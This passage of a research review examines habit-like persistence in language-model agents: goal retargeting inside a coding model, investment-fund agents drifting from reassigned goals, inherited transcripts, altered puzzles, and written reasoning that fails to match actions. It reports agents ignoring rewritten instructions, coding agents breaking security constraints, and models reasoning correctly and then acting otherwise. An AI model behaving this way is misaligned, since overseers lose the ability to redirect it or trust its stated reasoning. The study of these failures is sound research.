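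The experiment shows that an engineer could miss some of the routes by which a goal affects behaviour. When the researchers blocked 122 goal heads from reading the task list and the code, the model still did the next task about as well as before. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. If an engineer redirected only the smaller set, the old task might still affect the output through the other heads.

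The swap also stayed in place for everything the model wrote afterwards. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model keeps rereading its task from the prompt instead of carrying a goal forward from word to word. The Sokoban network likewise keeps revising its plan from the current board, which is why a plan that researchers impose tends to disappear once they stop editing. A lasting change of goal would have to alter what each network keeps returning to, which is the task list in the prompt for the language model and probably the learned weights that start a route at every target for the Sokoban network.

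## Tests on language-model agents: changed goals and familiar patterns

The coding model took up a substituted task when researchers edited its goal heads, but nobody had trained it to favour the original task. In other experiments, researchers change the agent's instructions or the problem without editing the network, then check whether the old pattern returns. In a language model, that pattern can come from the weights or from the context, the text that the model reads before each reply. An agent's context includes a record of its own earlier actions.

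In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) use a new conversation, with nothing carried over, to test whether a pattern came from the context or is stored in the weights. Only a pattern stored in the weights persists, and only that kind resembles the trained habits of rats and people. However, either kind could keep an agent repeating its old behavior after its goal changes.

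### Switching the goal in mid-task

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a lasting goal of low carbon emissions, but told each agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and notice when to switch goals. The researchers then scored ten more quarters of trading.

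An agent could fail by putting new money into high-emission stocks or by not selling the ones it already held. The score for new money compares the switched agent with one that pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks and the switched agent puts in 60%, the switched agent's drift score is 0.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in how it invested new money in any of the 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money almost perfectly, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell. Across models, drift was larger for unsold stocks than for new purchases. Unsold stocks are weak evidence of a habit, because an agent that leaves them alone isn't repeating an earlier action.

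*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. This time low emissions was the temporary goal and profit was the lasting one. The models consistently recognised when to switch goals, and most drifted little afterwards. The main exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

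Another of their tests is closer to retargeting because the agent gets no message telling it to switch goals. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal and left the record of its earlier trades in place. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although Sonnet did much better when it could reason at length before acting.

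The test can't show why some models kept pursuing profit. They may have been copying their earlier trades. They may have missed the edit, or noticed it but treated the long record of trades as a better guide to what they should do. Throughout the second phase they also read messages that argued for profit, which may have influenced them.

Later results suggest that current agents readily follow a new request when a user states it openly. *RealCLI* (2026) tested 11 models on command-line tasks. They passed 98.8% of the scenarios in which the requirements changed several times, but only 54.4% of those that required them to keep to earlier constraints and 29.3% of those with conflicting instructions from different points in the conversation. The models dropped old instructions that still applied much more often than they kept following ones that no longer did.

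### Copying the text in view

Arike and colleagues investigated why a longer first phase led to more drift. They replaced that phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift mostly fell well below its original level, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies and trades with random text. Drift now rose with the number of nonsense replies, as if the agents were continuing the pattern. But most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and an agent that copies nonsense gets a high drift score without pursuing the old goal.

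Giving one model another model's transcript is a cleaner test because it changes the context without changing the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never put new money into the wrong stocks after its own first phase, sometimes did so when it continued a transcript from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not drift in 30 quarters of their own trading, but did when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order, most models recovered from the inherited transcript.

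Training can also make a model favour one goal over another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three coding models more readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy than instructions that protected them. Copying the context alone would not produce this difference, so the difference probably comes from training. Violations also tended to increase as the conversation went on, which suggests that the context contributes too.

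A goal-switching test therefore mainly detects patterns in the context, but it can also reveal a bias toward one goal in the weights if researchers repeat it with the two goals swapped. An engineer who changes an agent's goal partway through a task could remove the patterns in the context by deleting the old transcript, but removing a learned pattern would take further training or another edit to the weights.

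### Altered puzzles

When a puzzle starts a new conversation, the model has no earlier actions to copy. If someone changes a detail of a famous puzzle and the model still gives the original answer, that answer must come from the weights, cued by the puzzle's wording. This makes the test a kind of response remapping.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 simplified versions of well-known puzzles. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the number of rabbits grows each month in a famous sequence. One simplified version makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model took permanently infertile to mean temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence.

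To rule out simple misreading, the researchers had another model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer showed that the model had noticed the changed condition. Counting only answers that did, Qwen3-235B solved 74% of the puzzles in its ordinary mode and 38% when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 52%, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3, the model it was built from.

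Jang and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. These are its scores on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, again counting only answers that took in the conditions:

| Limit on reasoning | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 54% | 31% |
| 6,000 tokens | 44% | 52% |
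| 10,000 tokens | 40% | 58% |
| No limit | 33% | 75% |

In the remapping experiments, people gave fewer old responses when they had more time to prepare. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, did worse on altered problems the longer it reasoned, although longer reasoning helped on the originals. Some of the errors may be reasonable guesses about what the user meant, since the models often treated an odd condition as a typo. Adding hints that there were no typos and that the model should follow the instructions raised its score on the altered problems to only 38–45%.

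Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found the same kind of error in newer models without extended reasoning. They removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original riddle, the safest of three doors leads to a lion that must be dead because it hasn't eaten in three years. In the altered version, the lion hasn't eaten in three days, and another door leads to an empty room.

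The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word, to see which riddles it had memorised.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
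| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |

A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links the errors to something stored in the weights. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones, so a stored answer doesn't have to determine the response.

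The error still occurs in the latest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 544 easy questions to 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. The best models rarely answered incorrectly, and GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try. The test wasn't designed around altered puzzles, so it doesn't show how often current models fail on them.

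*MemTrapBench* (2026) sets a similar trap within a conversation. It gives a model 30 to 40 turns of problems that need the same complicated strategy, then a problem with a simple solution. If the model uses the complicated strategy on that last problem, but not when it gets the same problem in a fresh conversation, the earlier turns caused the error.

### Why written reasoning doesn't prove planning

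The reasoning a model writes before it acts can itself follow a familiar pattern, so it may not be the plan behind the action. The model that treated infertile rabbits as fertile wrote a long, orderly derivation that was itself the learned response. Even a written comparison of options may not affect what the model does.

A model can also reason correctly and then do something else. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses the term "response realization failure" for cases where a model works out which of several conflicting instructions takes priority, but its answer or action doesn't follow that instruction. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model failed to carry out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

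Such a mismatch can have causes other than habit. Menon and colleagues saw agents name the right goal and still leave money in the wrong stocks, but for some models the instructions were part of the cause. GPT-5-mini drifted from the goal unless the instructions said that the budget included stocks it already held.

Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside their coding model. They began the model's next line of code with a misleading fragment to see whether it would recover. When the fragment kept the model from writing code for the correct next task, the goal heads often still encoded that task, and the model often began it on the following line.

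Researchers can test whether written reasoning guides an action by changing the predicted result of one option in the text and seeing whether the model chooses differently. If it makes the same choice whatever the predicted result, the written comparison isn't controlling the action.

### A devaluation experiment for a language model

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that would make an outcome worthless after training a model to earn it, which none of these tests does. They want to know why some people repeat actions despite unwanted consequences, as in obsessive-compulsive disorder. One explanation is weak goal-directed control, in which the person has a poor record of which action earns which outcome. The other is excess habit, in which the link from cue to response has become too strong.

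The experimenters would reward a language-model agent for giving particular responses to particular cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. As in the lever experiments, they would test the agent without feedback. They would also check whether it has learned which outcome each response earns. Finally, they would disable the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses.

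| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent keep responding for the worthless outcome? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Its knowledge is impaired | Its knowledge is intact |
| What happens when experimenters silence the pathway? | It keeps responding | It adjusts to the outcome's new value |

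If both copies stopped responding for the worthless outcome, the longer training would have produced no measurable habit, as in the failed attempts to create habits in people by overtraining them. Telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value looks safer than using a zero-reward phase. If the agent kept giving the trained response during that phase while its weights were still changing, the missing rewards could weaken the response directly.

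Unlike rats, language models have been trained on texts about habits, so an agent might keep responding after long training simply because those texts describe that behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask models from other developers to predict the behavioural results in advance, and would discount any match that those models had predicted. They would also give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training. If that copy behaved like the trained one, the experiment could not show that training had any effect beyond that of the description. Silencing the pathway avoids much of this problem, because the agent receives the same input before and after.

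However, experimenters can run the silencing test only if they can tell the agent's goal-directed and habit components apart. If they can't, Schulz and Scheuber would have to rely on behavioural results that the other models did not predict. Sen Sharma and colleagues found goal heads that may be part of the goal-directed component, but they did not identify a cue-to-response pathway to silence.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built an agent that meets the condition by design. One controller looks up habits in a stored list, another uses a language model to predict the results of possible actions, and a third component weighs their outputs and picks the action. A researcher could switch off the habit controller, but the agent didn't learn its habits, which the designers took from 571 pairs of cues and actions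 reported in studies of people. Switching it off would therefore confirm how the agent works, but wouldn't show whether training by reward produces a separate habit pathway.
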